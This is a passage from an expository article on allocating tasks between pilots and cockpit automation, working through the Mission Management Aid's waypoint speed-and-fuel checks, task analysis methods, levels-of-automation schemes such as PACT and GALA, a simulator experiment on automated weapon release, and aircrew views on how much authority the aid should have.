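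With 8 minutes to go, the demanded speed is 60 miles divided by 8 minutes, or 450 knots, which is within the limit. At that speed the engines burn 60 kg a minute, so the leg takes 480 kg and leaves 120 kg of combat fuel. The aircraft passes both tests, so the pilot hears nothing.

Now suppose headquarters wants the aircraft at the waypoint in 7 minutes. The demanded speed rises to about 514 knots, which is over the limit. The MMA warns the pilot and starts the advice task without calculating the fuel.

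If the limit on the same leg were 540 knots, 514 knots would be acceptable and the MMA would go on to the second test. At 514 knots the engines burn 90 kg a minute, or 630 kg in 7 minutes. That would put combat fuel 30 kg below zero, so the pilot would get a warning about fuel instead.

The last two cases differ only in the speed limit. The aircraft was short of fuel in both, but when the limit was 500 knots the pilot received a warning about speed alone. If he knew that the limit was cautious, he might decide to exceed it by 14 knots and use up part of his landing reserve without realising it. Running both tests every time would prevent this.

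Davies wrote that the decision process mirrors the "mentally intensive process currently used by Aircrew", which may explain why the fuel test comes second. A pilot can work out a speed with one division, but predicting fuel at an unfamiliar speed takes more effort, so it makes sense to skip the prediction if the speed is impossible. A computer does not need this shortcut. According to the Wright Laboratory volume, R. Yadrick and colleagues had warned at the 1990 workshop that designers who simply divide up the existing tasks may preserve an inferior way of working.

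### How the tasks connect

The first case can be laid out as a chain in which each result becomes information for the next step. Davies treats the two checks as parts of one task. The first row represents the unnamed task that supplies the demanded speed.

| Step | Information it needs | Result | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the demanded speed | 60 miles, 8 minutes | 450 knots | Speed check starts |
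| Check the speed | 450 knots, limit of 500 | Within the limit | Fuel prediction starts |
| Predict the fuel | 450 knots, 60 kg a minute, fuel on board, later needs | 120 kg of combat fuel | Fuel check starts |
| Check the fuel | 120 kg of combat fuel | Not below zero | No warning |
| Advise on the next waypoint | A failed speed or fuel check | Not needed | Pilot would receive advice |

The chain shows how a decision in one function affects others. Suppose the pilot accepts a re-route around a missile battery that adds 4 miles to the leg but still has to arrive in 8 minutes. The demanded speed rises from 450 to 480 knots. If the engines burn 70 kg of fuel a minute at that speed, the leg now takes 560 kg, and the combat fuel falls by two-thirds, from 120 kg to 40 kg.

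A list of functions would put "avoid threats", "arrive on time" and "manage fuel" on separate lines, and would not show that avoiding threats had affected fuel management. Davies noted that the waypoint task covers time, position and fuel management, even though the team had set out to study the functions in isolation. If the designers had given all fuel management to the computer and all position management to the pilot, this one calculation would have passed between computer and pilot several times.

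Writing out the information also forces designers to define it. Covering 60 miles in 8 minutes requires a ground speed of 450 knots, but an aircraft's structural limit applies to its airspeed. In a 60-knot headwind, the pilot would need an airspeed of 510 knots, and an aircraft that passed the speed check on ground speed would fail it on airspeed. Davies does not specify which speed the rule uses. A designer could list the task as "manage time" without noticing the question, but somebody would have to settle it before programming the task.

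Clare's helicopter project used software to help with this kind of checking. The engineers drew diagrams of the data passing between processes, and the program tested whether the diagrams stayed consistent as they became more detailed. Such a check can find a task that needs a wind speed no other task supplies, but not a task that everyone forgot to include.

The chain can also loop. If the MMA advises the pilot to fly straight to a later waypoint and he accepts, the distance and time change, so the first step has to start again. Davies does not explain how the MMA produced this advice or what would stop it from recommending one change after another.

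### Time, competition and uncertainty

The waypoint model contains the time at which the aircraft must arrive, but not how long the task takes or how long its answer remains valid. Suppose the aircraft has 7.5 minutes to cover the 60 miles, which requires 480 knots, and the pilot is flying at 450 when the answer appears. If he is busy with a threat and stays at 450 for 3 minutes, he will have 4.5 minutes to cover the remaining 37.5 miles, which requires 500 knots, exactly the limit. If he delays any longer, he cannot arrive on time, even though the original answer was correct. A useful task model would therefore record a deadline for the pilot's response. It would also record how long he needs to read and act on the output, which designers must know to check his workload.

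The task models also omit competition between tasks. A late arrival, a failed fuel pump and a missile radar can all produce a stimulus within a few seconds of each other, but each model describes how to handle only one of them, not which should wait. The MMA's interface did rank messages by the pilot's current objective, but this ranking was in a different part of the system, so anyone reading the task models alone could not tell what a pilot under attack would see first.

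The rule also treats its information as exact. In the first case, the aircraft had 120 kg of combat fuel and was predicted to use 2,280 kg before landing. If that prediction was 6 per cent too low, the aircraft would need another 137 kg, which is more than its combat fuel. The MMA would have given no warning, because the combat fuel it calculated was above zero.

Designers can correct this without giving up fixed rules. They could include the likely error in the task's information and have the MMA give a cautionary message whenever the margin is smaller than the error. Clare and colleagues used a similarly cautious rule to identify ships. A contact moving at more than 30 knots is unlikely to be a fishing boat, but it could be a warship or a modern merchant ship. Their software checked whether each possibility could be ruled out instead of looking for the best match, so that it would not label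 a ship friendly while there was still a small chance that it was hostile. This caution leaves more unidentified contacts for somebody to deal with.

### What experts find hard to explain

Speed and fuel are easy to put into a rule because crews already discuss them in numbers. R.D. Ellis and colleagues at the Defence Research Agency in Farnborough needed expertise that was harder to put into rules when they built two advisory systems for naval aircrew, one for hunting submarines and another for attacking ships. In their paper in the Wright Laboratory proceedings, they call knowledge acquisition, which means obtaining expertise and putting it into a usable form, the classic bottleneck in building such systems.

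For the ship-attack adviser, they used a method called KADS, which sorts an expert's knowledge into four layers. In the waypoint example, the *domain* layer would contain the things involved, such as waypoints, times and fuel. The *inference* layer would contain simple conclusions, such as the speed needed to cover a distance in a given time. The *task* layer would put these conclusions in order, with speed before fuel. The *strategy* layer would determine when to change that order, for instance by abandoning the timetable when a missile battery starts tracking the aircraft. Davies's example has the first three layers but lacks the strategy layer, where a designer would have to deal with competing tasks.

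KADS was good enough to produce a first prototype. But the team had learned from the submarine adviser, which was further along, that an expert may be unable to describe what he sees in enough detail for a computer. The commander looks at a display of sonobuoys, floating devices that listen for submarines, and decides which ones to monitor. Ellis and colleagues traced most of the prototype's faults to its poor description of the tactical situation, which in the MMA model is a weakness in the information more than in the decision rule.

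The team therefore stopped relying on the expert's explanations and studied his choices. They took snapshots during a simulated hunt, recorded measurements for each buoy, and noted whether the operator had decided to monitor it. They then used a statistical technique called a repertory grid to group buoys with similar measurements. When the expert saw the groups, he recognised that they matched the buoys' relative positions in the line laid to catch the submarine, which nobody had spotted in the numbers. The team used such results to revise the measurements and then ran more trials with expert operators.

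This technique helps find missing information, but it starts from the operator's choices, which can be wrong. On one of the team's plots, a label beside one buoy reads "Mistake by Operator!", and a rule that reproduced every choice would also reproduce this mistake.

Ellis and colleagues also proposed using the critical decision method, an interview technique developed by the psychologist Gary Klein. The interviewer takes an expert back through a difficult incident and asks what he knew, expected and assumed at each decision. For the waypoint task, a pilot might describe a day when he was a minute late and did nothing because he expected to make up the time on the next leg. The MMA's rule covers only the next waypoint, so it would have warned him. The method works only if memorable incidents also explain ordinary behaviour, and its originators had not designed it for building software.

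Also in the 1994 Wright Laboratory proceedings, Christopher Miller and Victor Riley of Honeywell described an American attempt to avoid much of the interviewing. Pilots flew a simulator while a learning program looked for cases where they achieved a known goal by a method not among the computer's stored plans. The program worked out how the pilot's actions had achieved the goal, then produced a general plan and a list of the information a pilot would need to carry it out. Developing a new tactical plan took about an hour instead of about a week. Raters judged the lists as accurate as those written by engineers, and more complete and consistent.

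Most of this work concerned the single problem of defeating surface-to-air missile sites, so it doesn't show that the same saving is possible across a whole mission. Engineers also still had to write the account of what causes what in combat that the program started from. Even so, the program addressed a weakness of the interviews, since pilots do things they never think to mention.

### Hierarchical task analysis and the decision ladder

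The MMA team's way of describing tasks had precedents. In 1953 R.B. Miller devised a method that listed the display, control, action and feedback for each part of an operator's job. In the 1960s, researchers developed hierarchical task analysis to train operators in the steel and petrochemical industries. In this method, the analyst divides a goal into smaller and smaller goals until there is enough detail for the purpose. Stanton (2006) reported in *Hierarchical task analysis* that the method had been in continuous use for more than thirty years.

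*Hierarchical Task Analysis* (Annett, 2003) describes each unit of the analysis as having a goal, an input that activates it, an action, and feedback that shows whether the operator has reached the goal. The input corresponds to the MMA's stimulus and part of its information, but the feedback has no equivalent. Someone hammering a nail keeps checking whether it is flush with the wood and stops when it is, but the waypoint task ends when the MMA has issued its warning, whether or not the pilot acts on it. *New graphical and text-based notations for representing task decomposition hierarchies* (Huddlestone and Stanton, 2016) treats exit conditions as central to the method, alongside sequence and triggers. An exit condition for the waypoint task might be that the aircraft is again predicted to arrive on time, or that the pilot has chosen to be late.

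Hierarchical task analysis can also represent competition between goals. The analyst's plan for the smaller goals may be a fixed sequence, a choice that depends on circumstances, or a requirement to pursue two goals at once. The last kind would show that a pilot has to check his time while avoiding a missile battery. The MMA's chain of speed and fuel checks combines a sequence with a choice, but it cannot show the pilot doing two things at the same time.

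Annett recommends multiplying the probability of a failure by the severity of its consequences, and stopping the analysis when the result is acceptable. An error that often makes the aircraft two seconds late may need no further study, while a rare error in the fuel prediction could cause the loss of the aircraft and deserves closer study. The analyst usually has to estimate both figures, but the method still directs attention to what could go wrong, whereas an MMA model can be complete without including any way the task could fail.

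The decision ladder came from Jens Rasmussen's work on industrial plants at a Danish nuclear research establishment. Rasmussen noted in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator* that reviews of major failures and accidents had found a large human contribution in 70 per cent of cases. One side of his ladder leads up from noticing a problem, through gathering information, to understanding the state of the system. At the top, the decision maker weighs possible outcomes against the goals. The other side leads down from choosing a target, through planning the steps, to carrying them out. Experts often take a shortcut across the ladder, as when a pilot sees that he is slightly late and opens the throttle without further thought.

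*A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model* (2010), an Australian defence report, describes the decision ladder as a tool for analysing what needs to be done, independently of how or by whom. Klein's recognition-primed model describes one strategy that experts use. Davies's example falls between the two because it states what has to be decided but copies how the aircrew decide it.

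The waypoint task covers most of the steps up one side of the ladder. These start with a new arrival time, continue with gathering the speed and fuel figures, and end with finding that the aircraft cannot arrive on time within its limits. The pilot then has to decide whether to arrive late, exceed the speed limit, use some of the fuel reserve or give up the target. That choice belongs at the top of the ladder, and in Davies's scheme it falls somewhere between the warning and ADVISE_NEXT_WAYPOINT.

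## Deciding which parts of a task the machine performs, and with what authority

A task model in the MMA's style records what starts a task and what it should produce, but not who performs it. The waypoint task involves checking the speed and then the fuel, and the sums are the same whether a pilot or a computer does them. Davies's version suggests that the computer was meant to do them, because the output is a warning to the pilot, who would not need one if he had done the sums himself. So the engineers had begun to allocate the task while describing it. They still had to find out whether crews would accept the machine doing it, and how much the machine could do without asking them.

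### Three questions for aircrew

The MMA team skipped the standard method's first step, comparing abilities. It modelled what crews already did, wrote software to do the same, and so proposed that the machine perform those tasks. It then showed the software to aircrew, explained that the allocation was based on their existing activities, and asked them to comment on the allocation. Davies lists three questions in the Wright Laboratory proceedings: whether the task was suitable for the machine, in the sense that the pilot felt comfortable with the MMA performing it; whether the MMA had performed it satisfactorily; and which of these levels of authority the machine should have.

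1. Do the task and do not inform the pilot.
2. Do the task and provide feedback.
3. Do nothing until instructed.

Some events in the demonstration fit these levels closely. The MMA acted and reported, as at level 2, when it switched the identification equipment to standby and notified the pilot. When the terrain-referenced navigation system degraded, the MMA worked at level 3, suggesting that the pilot fly higher, with 1,000 feet of clearance above the ground, which the pilot accepted.

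Asking the questions separately helps because different complaints need different fixes. If the MMA proposes diverting to an airfield with a closed runway, it has done the task badly, and the engineers can add runway reports to the information the task uses. A pilot who does not want a computer choosing airfields at all would object even if it always chose well.

Suitability and authority are harder to separate. A pilot may call the release of chaff unsuitable for a machine when he means that he wants to be asked first. He might not object to level 3. Comfort is also a measure of acceptance, and a pilot can be comfortable with a machine whose mistakes he has not yet seen.

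No level of authority lets the machine announce an action and proceed unless the pilot objects, or withhold advice until the pilot asks for it. The waypoint task raises another difficulty because it produces only information. The sensible reading of level 1 authority over this task is that the machine checks silently and alerts the pilot when a test fails. Read literally, though, level 1 would have the machine detect that the aircraft was going to be late and not tell the pilot. Under the sensible reading, the checking and the response to a failed check have different levels of authority, which a single number for the whole task cannot express.

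### Splitting a task into stages

Dearden's work on early design for BAE Systems led to a framework called IDA-S, which divides any function into information, decision, action and supervision. The designer states whether the person or the machine mainly performs each element. The framework began with advanced aircraft and was later extended to naval systems.

In the waypoint task, the information element would include the demanded speed, the speed limit and the fuel prediction. The decision is choosing a remedy if the aircraft cannot arrive on time within its limits. The action is moving the throttle or changing the route, and supervision is monitoring all of this and stepping in if something goes wrong. Designers could disagree about which element the two tests belong to, because comparing 514 knots with a limit of 500 is already a small decision.

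The MMA's levels leave supervision implicit. *A systematic treatment of supervision for use in function allocation* (Dearden, 2002) examines how to describe it. "The computer changes the speed" could describe a cockpit where the pilot watches each change, or one where he trusts the computer and deals with the threat display. His workload differs greatly between the two, even though the computer does the same thing.

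If each of the four elements can go to either the person or the machine, there are 16 possible divisions, and more if the two can share an element. Some are silly, but a design team that writes them down is less likely to settle on the first one it thought of. The team can use IDA-S to state the alternatives, but it still needs grounds for choosing between them.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered grounds for deciding which parts of a task to automate. They divided tasks into four stages, which are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying out the action. Each stage can lie anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, so a system may be highly automated in its analysis but hardly at all in its decisions. The model splits IDA-S's information element into two stages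 and has no separate stage for supervision.

Designers choose a level for each stage by first considering how it would affect the person's mental workload, situational awareness, complacency and skills. They then consider secondary criteria, such as the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. For the waypoint task, automatic analysis would spare the pilot some arithmetic, and he could still catch a bad result before acting on it. Automatic choice of a remedy would spare him more, but he might lose track of why the aircraft was flying at its new speed, and an error could use up his landing reserve. Applying these criteria still requires data on pilot performance, which Price thought engineers would never have.

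The German cockpit assistant CASSY, which was tested in a real aircraft, had different levels of authority for different tasks. It incorporated air traffic control instructions into the flight plan by itself. It also compared the pilots' actions with the plan, but generally it only warned them of deviations and left the flying to them. Pilots could also ask it to do things such as set a radio frequency. At the 1994 workshop, Gerlach and Onken reported on eleven hours of test flights from Braunschweig in June of that year. They said that automatic handling of the controllers' instructions was faster and less distracting than with existing flight management systems, and that the pilots particularly liked it. These are the developers' own impressions, unsupported by measurements, but they suggest that pilots may welcome a machine that re-plans without asking, provided that they keep control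 of the aircraft.

Human factors engineers at Airbus Defence and Space have since given each of the four stages in the 2000 model its own six-level scale, from no support to full automation (Ruscio, Metge and colleagues, 2024, *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*). That makes 1,296 combinations, so they provide a decision tree to help designers choose.

Their scale for information is unusual because it depends largely on who controls the filter. At the lower levels, the computer selects and highlights information according to the operator's settings. At the higher levels, the designer or the system sets the criteria, and the operator can at first change them, then only see them, and finally do neither. It would have been useful to ask who controls the criteria for the MMA's ranked list of threats, because a pilot may have full authority over his route and still have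 no say in which threats the software puts at the top.

The GALA example closely resembles the waypoint task. An arrival manager at an airport calculates a landing sequence and gives the controller advice, for instance that an aircraft should lose two minutes. The controller approves or changes the advice and speaks to the crew himself. Ruscio and colleagues place the calculation at the top level, which they define as completely decoupled from the human. But the controller sees the results in the same example, so the definitions can be hard to apply consistently, even for the people who wrote them.

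### The contracts of the Cognitive Cockpit

The Ministry of Defence returned to the problem in its Cognitive Cockpit project, a three-year programme led from Farnborough. Researchers there had earlier considered a "safety net" that would take control from a pilot who had lost consciousness or become disoriented. Taylor, Brown and Dickson report in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* that operators guardedly accepted the idea, but that the need to override the pilot's authority "proved hard to sell".

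The project used six levels called PACT, for pilot authorisation and control of tasks. The pilot makes a contract with the computer by assigning each task, or group of tasks, to one of these levels. Several of the levels' names come from the army's terms for the support one unit gives another.

| PACT level | What the computer does | What the pilot can do | Nearest MMA level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Acts with full autonomy | Interrupt it | 1, act without informing |
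| Direct Support | Advises, then acts unless the pilot revokes the action | Revoke the action | None |
| In Support | Advises, then acts if the pilot agrees | Accept the advice and authorise the action | 3, wait for instruction |
| Advisory | Advises | Accept the advice | None |
| At Call | Advises only when the pilot asks | Keep full authority | None |
| Under Command | Nothing | Keep full authority | None |

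The MMA's level 2 falls between Automatic and Direct Support, because the pilot is told about the action but isn't guaranteed a chance to stop it beforehand. The difference may be only a few seconds, but it matters a great deal when the action is releasing a missile rather than changing a radio frequency.

PACT also specifies what feedback the pilot gets at each level. Under Direct Support, he gets feedback on the action and an alert if it fails. At the Automatic level, he gets failure warnings and an indication of whether the function is on or off, with further information only if needed. The MMA's levels define feedback only as present or absent, and do not specify whether a pilot who asked not to be informed would still want to know about a failure.

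Contracts can allow the level to change during a flight, but the pilot or his planners set the terms beforehand. This makes automatic action easier to accept, since the computer is doing what he told it to do, but it also means he decides with less information. On the ground, a pilot can agree that the computer should release chaff whenever a certain radar tracks him, and then meet that radar when he has almost no chaff left and the worst of the defences still ahead. In the example given by Taylor and colleagues, a shortage of chaff can trigger a lower level, but this requires somebody to have anticipated the shortage.

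Taylor and colleagues write that the pilot keeps authority and delegates "responsibility for the performance of tasks", but he would still be accountable for a contract that left him without chaff.

### Three ways to divide the waypoint task

Suppose again that the waypoint is 60 nautical miles away, the speed limit is 500 knots, and headquarters has just brought the arrival time forward from 8 minutes to 7. The aircraft is flying at 450 knots and would now have to fly at 514. It has 600 kg of fuel to spend on this leg before it starts to use its landing reserve. If the engines burn about 80 kg a minute at or just below 500 knots, and 90 kg at 514, there are three possible remedies:

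| Remedy | Arrival | Combat fuel left | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly at the limit of 500 knots | 12 seconds late | 24 kg | Misses the new time |
| Cut 2 miles off the leg and fly at 497 knots | On time | 40 kg | Passes closer to a missile battery |
| Fly at 514 knots | On time | 30 kg short | Exceeds the limit and uses landing reserve |

Under the first allocation, the pilot does nearly everything, and the computer only displays the distance, time and fuel (Under Command). He has to notice that the new time affects this waypoint, remember the limit, and divide 60 miles by 7 minutes. He also needs the fuel consumption at speeds he was not planning to fly, and he has to remember to redo the sums if the wind changes. If he is busy, he may not think of cutting the corner. The advantage is that he knows how he got his answer and which parts he guessed.

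Under the second (In Support), the computer gathers the information, runs the tests and shows him the three remedies, then changes the speed or route when he chooses one. He no longer does the arithmetic, but he needs to know what it left out. The computer may have treated a cautious speed limit as a fixed one, or may be using the missile battery's old position. He also needs to see the remedies' drawbacks side by side, and to choose before the delay changes them.

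Under the third, Direct Support, the computer picks the remedy and carries it out unless the pilot stops it. Suppose a rule tells it to stay within the speed limit, avoid known threats and accept a small delay. It announces that it will accelerate to 500 knots in ten seconds and arrive 12 seconds late. If the pilot agrees, he need not do anything. He has ten seconds to decide, and to do so he must know the rule, or at least what the computer has sacrificed. If another aircraft is due over the same waypoint 15 seconds behind him, the delay will use up most of the gap between them.

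He also has to know what will happen if he says no. Ruscio and colleagues recommend that designers specify a fallback for this case. In the example, if revoking the action leaves the aircraft at 450 knots, it will arrive a minute late, which is far worse than the 12 seconds he objected to.

All three versions use the same stimulus and the same two tests, but they differ in timing and in the information that passes between pilot and computer. The task model therefore has to change once the designers have chosen a level of authority. A model for the third version needs a period for objections and a fallback, both of which would be meaningless in the first.

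### An experiment with partial and full automation

This kind of reasoning suggests what a pilot would have to do, but cannot establish whether he would do it well. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) tested a similar choice by automating one task to different degrees and measuring how pilots performed the others.

Eleven men and one woman took part. Their experience ranged from just under 100 flying hours to 5,500, averaging 1,183. They flew a single-seat simulator along a "highway in the sky" drawn on the main display, while watching five lights and four gauges and correcting any that went wrong. They also had to find targets on the ground, identify each as a cube, sphere or pyramid, and fire the right weapon for that shape.

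In every condition, the pilots flew the aircraft and monitored the lights and gauges by hand. In the manual condition, they also did all of the targeting. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and selected a weapon, and the pilot checked its choices and fired. With full automation, the computer fired as well. Each pilot flew three manual trials of four minutes and two automated trials of six minutes, so that the total time, the number of targets and the number of faults to correct were the same with and without automation. Half of the pilots used partial automation first, and the other half used full automation first.

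To make sure the pilots monitored the fully automated system, Hancock told them he would ask how many targets it had destroyed correctly. The computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target in each automated trial. Pilots using full automation missed this error only once.

Hancock reports that tracking (how closely the pilots followed the highway) was worst in manual trials, better with partial automation and best with full automation. But the printed averages show the opposite, with a tracking error of 1.19 in manual trials and 1.37 in automated ones. The rest of the article consistently describes an improvement, so the averages may be a misprint, but the size of the benefit remains in doubt.

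The lights and gauges gave a different result. Pilots took an average of 3.28 seconds to respond with partial automation and 3.81 seconds with full automation. Responses were therefore about half a second, or 16 per cent, slower when the computer did the firing. Neither condition differed significantly from manual control.

Hancock's explanation is that a pilot who must approve each shot can look away, because the computer cannot fire without him. If the computer may fire at any moment, he has to keep watching the middle of the display, and the lights and gauges were off to one side. The same might apply to the waypoint task, where the pilot can forget about timing until the computer requests permission to change speed, but may need to check regularly on one that changes speed by itself.

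This explanation is plausible, but Hancock did not track the pilots' eyes, and his instructions gave them some of their reason to watch the machine. A pilot who doesn't expect to be questioned afterwards may stop checking a machine that has been right for months. Full automation would then free more of the pilot's attention than it did in the simulator, until the machine fired at the wrong target.

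Hancock had also expected pilots to find full automation more demanding, because it left them responsible for shots they did not control. Their answers to questionnaires about workload and mood did not differ between conditions. Hancock suggests that the longer automated trials may have concealed a difference in workload, since people tend to report more workload after a longer task.

He concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release. His measurements only partly support this, because full automation produced better tracking while partial automation produced quicker responses to faults, and he admits that the two are hard to weigh against each other. The statistical evidence for both differences is weak. With twelve pilots, a comparison of this type normally needs a test value of about 2.20 to be significant, and the two values were 2.25 and 2.28.

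### Whether levels predict performance

Grading automation by level goes back at least to 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale in a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. Researchers have since tried to use levels to predict how people will perform. They usually predict that more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but leaves people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over by hand.

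Jamieson and Skraaning dispute that this holds for complex work. They took the four experiments in the meta-analysis that used participants other than students and added one of their own, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scale simulator. For each experiment, they listed the rank correlation between the level of automation and the result. A value of 1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell with every increase, and 0 means there was no consistent trend.

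Routine performance showed no trend in three of the five experiments. It improved with automation in one experiment, with airline pilots, and worsened in another (−0.82), in which military personnel planned routes for uncrewed aircraft. Situational awareness showed no trend in three experiments. In the nuclear simulator, it improved as automation increased, contrary to the usual prediction.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the method treats any difference that falls short of statistical significance as no difference. Professional participants are scarce, so experiments with them can easily be too small to detect a real effect. Jamieson and Skraaning had doubts about the ranking method, but used it so that their results could be compared with the meta-analysis. Still, those who want designers to rely on the prediction need to show that it holds, and these five experiments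 give a cockpit designer very little reason to trust it.

Some practitioners had already become dissatisfied with levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite an American government and industry group which found that several airlines had begun with a rigid hierarchy of levels for their pilots but abandoned it with experience. A pilot can select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight director in various combinations, which can't be ranked from less automation to more. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, nobody said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone was finding levels useful.

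Jamieson and Skraaning were answering a paper by David Kaber of North Carolina State University. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber's paper opened a special issue of a human factors journal on whether research methods were lagging behind the makers of automated cars, trucks and drones. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, Kaber accepted that experiments on levels of automation had produced conflicting results. He defended levels as handy, thought that finer distinctions would improve the predictions, and warned against discarding the concept before there was a replacement. He also pointed out that the car industry had adopted levels as a standard for automated driving.

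Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model which predicts poorly is not useful in safety-critical design, and that a concept with a 65-year record of imprecise predictions has had enough time to prove itself. They noted that the driving standard leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane keeping, although both intervene in the control of the car. They also listed questions from their own design work that levels of automation do not address, such as whether a crew should deal with many separate automated systems or with one that represents them all. The MMA's designers faced the same question and chose a single aid that sat above the separate systems.

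Another group of critics wants to replace levels with an analysis of how people and machines depend on each other. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues complained in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that function allocation, adaptive automation, adjustable autonomy and several related approaches all use levels of autonomy as their benchmark. In the special issue, Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich proposed "interdependence analysis" as a more useful design tool. For the waypoint task, such an analysis might record that the computer needs the pilot to specify whether the speed limit is firm, and that the pilot needs the computer to show how much fuel each remedy would use. PACT's In Support level requires advice and authorisation but specifies neither exchange, so one cockpit could work much better than another even if both complied with it.

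Ruscio and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They acknowledge that existing schemes often treat a function as belonging to either the person or the machine, and that a high level of automation can create a supervision task that designers did not foresee. They reply that engineers still have to map out who does what before they can design an interface, and that a shared vocabulary helps different professions discuss it. This reply supports using GALA to describe designs, but GALA's developers still planned to test whether it predicts performance any better than older schemes.

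A safety framework from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, tries to draw on both approaches. It notes that some organisations use levels while others classify automation by function, and it adopts terms that separate what a type of automation means for the machine from what it means for the pilot. The older idea remains strong among military researchers. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, a conference paper about a testbed for pilots working with AI, treats the "autonomy relationship" between the two as an essential parameter to master.

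Much of the disagreement comes from using levels of automation both to specify software and to predict how pilots will behave. An instruction such as "do not change the route until the pilot accepts" is clear to a programmer, and testers can check whether the software follows it. But a designer choosing between that instruction and "change the route unless the pilot objects" needs to know how pilots will behave under each. The scales cannot yet predict this reliably, so the designer has to build both versions and let aircrew fly them.

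## What aircrew made of the division in the Mission Management Aid trial

The nine aircrew who assessed the MMA watched a scripted mission instead of flying it. Davies, who reported their conclusions in the Wright Laboratory proceedings of the 1994 workshop, admitted that the session was really a demonstration.

### The scripted mission

The nine aircrew had experience of a wide range of aircraft. They looked at two screens driven by a network of workstations. The first showed a map with the known threats and the least risky route, drawn as a line reaching about 10 kilometres ahead and coloured red wherever a missile could engage the aircraft. A side view showed how much vertical clearance the aircraft had when it flew beneath a threat zone. The second screen showed fuel, weapons, warning receivers and a "risk display" meant to show the machine's interpretation of the danger.

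In the script, the aircraft took off from Münster to attack a power station in the Harz mountains. On the way, a fuel transfer failed, the navigation system degraded and headquarters delayed the attack by three minutes. Over hostile territory, missile sites acquired the aircraft several times and the MMA proposed new routes. The MMA armed the weapons automatically as the aircraft neared the start of its attack run. During the attack, another missile system acquired the aircraft when there was no time to re-route, so the MMA released chaff and flares. Fuel ran low on the way home, and the MMA offered a choice between another airfield and a tanker.

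Davies's description of the script includes faults in the aircraft's systems but no failures of the MMA itself. The crews therefore had to decide how much authority to give it without seeing how it failed. They each filled in a questionnaire before discussing the broader issues as a group, which at least let them record their own opinions first.

### The answers by task

The table gives the crews' answers to the three questions about suitability, performance and authority. At level 1 the aid acts without reporting, at level 2 it acts and reports, and at level 3 it waits for instructions.

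| Task | Doubts about giving it to the machine | Doubts about how the MMA did it | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic monitoring | None reported | None reported | Level 1 |
| Re-routing | None reported | Two of nine | Level 3 for eight of nine |
| Defensive options | Three of nine | Some, number not given | Level 2, but one wanted level 3 |
| Automatic weapon arming | Two of nine | None reported | Level 2, but one wanted level 3 for the attack option |
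| Other tasks | None reported | None reported | Level 2 |

The two who were unhappy with the re-routing said it left out factors they would normally consider, such as the weather. Engineers could fix that by giving the MMA a weather report. But eight of the nine wanted the MMA to wait for instructions before re-routing, and at least six of those eight had not made that complaint, so better information alone would probably not have changed their minds.

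The pattern was reversed for the defensive options. Three crew members had doubts about giving these to the machine, but only one wanted it to wait. At least two of the doubters were apparently still willing to let it release chaff and flares and report it afterwards. A pilot might dislike a computer doing this but still prefer it to a delay while a missile is approaching.

### From tasks back to functions

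Davies concluded that the crews immediately accepted the machine's responsibility for managing fuel and time, but showed "fairly unanimous resistance" to giving it the same level of responsibility for position and electronic warfare.

The answers on re-routing support this for position management. The evidence on electronic warfare is much weaker, since most of the crew put the defensive options at level 2. Perhaps Davies meant only that crews would let the machine monitor fuel silently but wanted to hear about any chaff it released. Or the resistance may have come out in the group discussion, where a general question about electronic warfare could well have drawn a firmer refusal than one about chaff. Her paper does not show which explanation is right. A designer who read only the conclusion might make every chaff release wait for the pilot's permission, though just one of the nine had asked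 for that.

The crews' acceptance of fuel and time management also needs qualifying, because the MMA proposed remedies for the fuel shortage and the delayed attack but did not change the flight by itself in either case. The crews were therefore comparing a machine that calculated fuel with one that proposed where to fly. If they had been asked in the questionnaire whether the MMA should divert to another airfield on its own authority, their answers might have been much closer to those for re-routing.

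### What eight test pilots had wanted in 1990

Mark Hicks and Ian Ross of British Aerospace had already asked eight of the company's test pilots, who had 31,400 hours of fast-jet flying between them, about automation. Their paper in the Wright Laboratory proceedings of the 1990 workshop covers engines, fuel, sensors, defences and tactics. Hicks and Ross used questionnaires and structured interviews, in which the pilots had to imagine most of the machines they were asked about. They then sorted the answers on a ten-step scale, from the pilot doing everything to the machine acting autonomously.

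The aircrew thought fuel systems were already highly automated, but they still wanted to approve any automatic procedure that would affect the aircraft's performance, such as moving fuel between tanks in a way that shifted the centre of gravity. After battle damage, they were happy for the aircraft to reconfigure itself without explaining the fault, as long as it told them immediately about any loss of performance. In both cases, they cared more about whether the machine's action would change how the aircraft flew than about which system it was managing.

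The same distinction appeared in their answers about defences. Most thought that an automatic defensive system should act and notify the pilot at once, which is the MMA's level 2. But all eight opposed connecting it to the flight controls so that it could turn the aircraft sharply to escape a missile. They would accept a prompt such as "break port" but wanted to make the turn themselves. Their reasons included system errors, enemy deception and the risk of injury, but their opposition was so strong that Hicks and Ross thought the idea fundamentally "went against the grain". The MMA's planned reflex response, which could ultimately manoeuvre the aircraft, would have met the same objection.

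All eight also insisted on releasing weapons themselves. The MMA only armed the weapons, which may be why at most two of the nine aircrew worried about it.

Both groups would let a machine use up chaff and tell them about it, and both wanted control over where the aircraft went. This agreement makes it less likely that the MMA crews were only reacting to faults in one prototype. However, both groups were commenting on machines they had not flown. Hicks and Ross cautioned that eight pilots could not represent the whole pilot population, and that experienced test pilots might be warier of automation than pilots just joining squadrons. They added that pilots' opinions may be wrong and will probably change.

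### Why some tasks met more resistance

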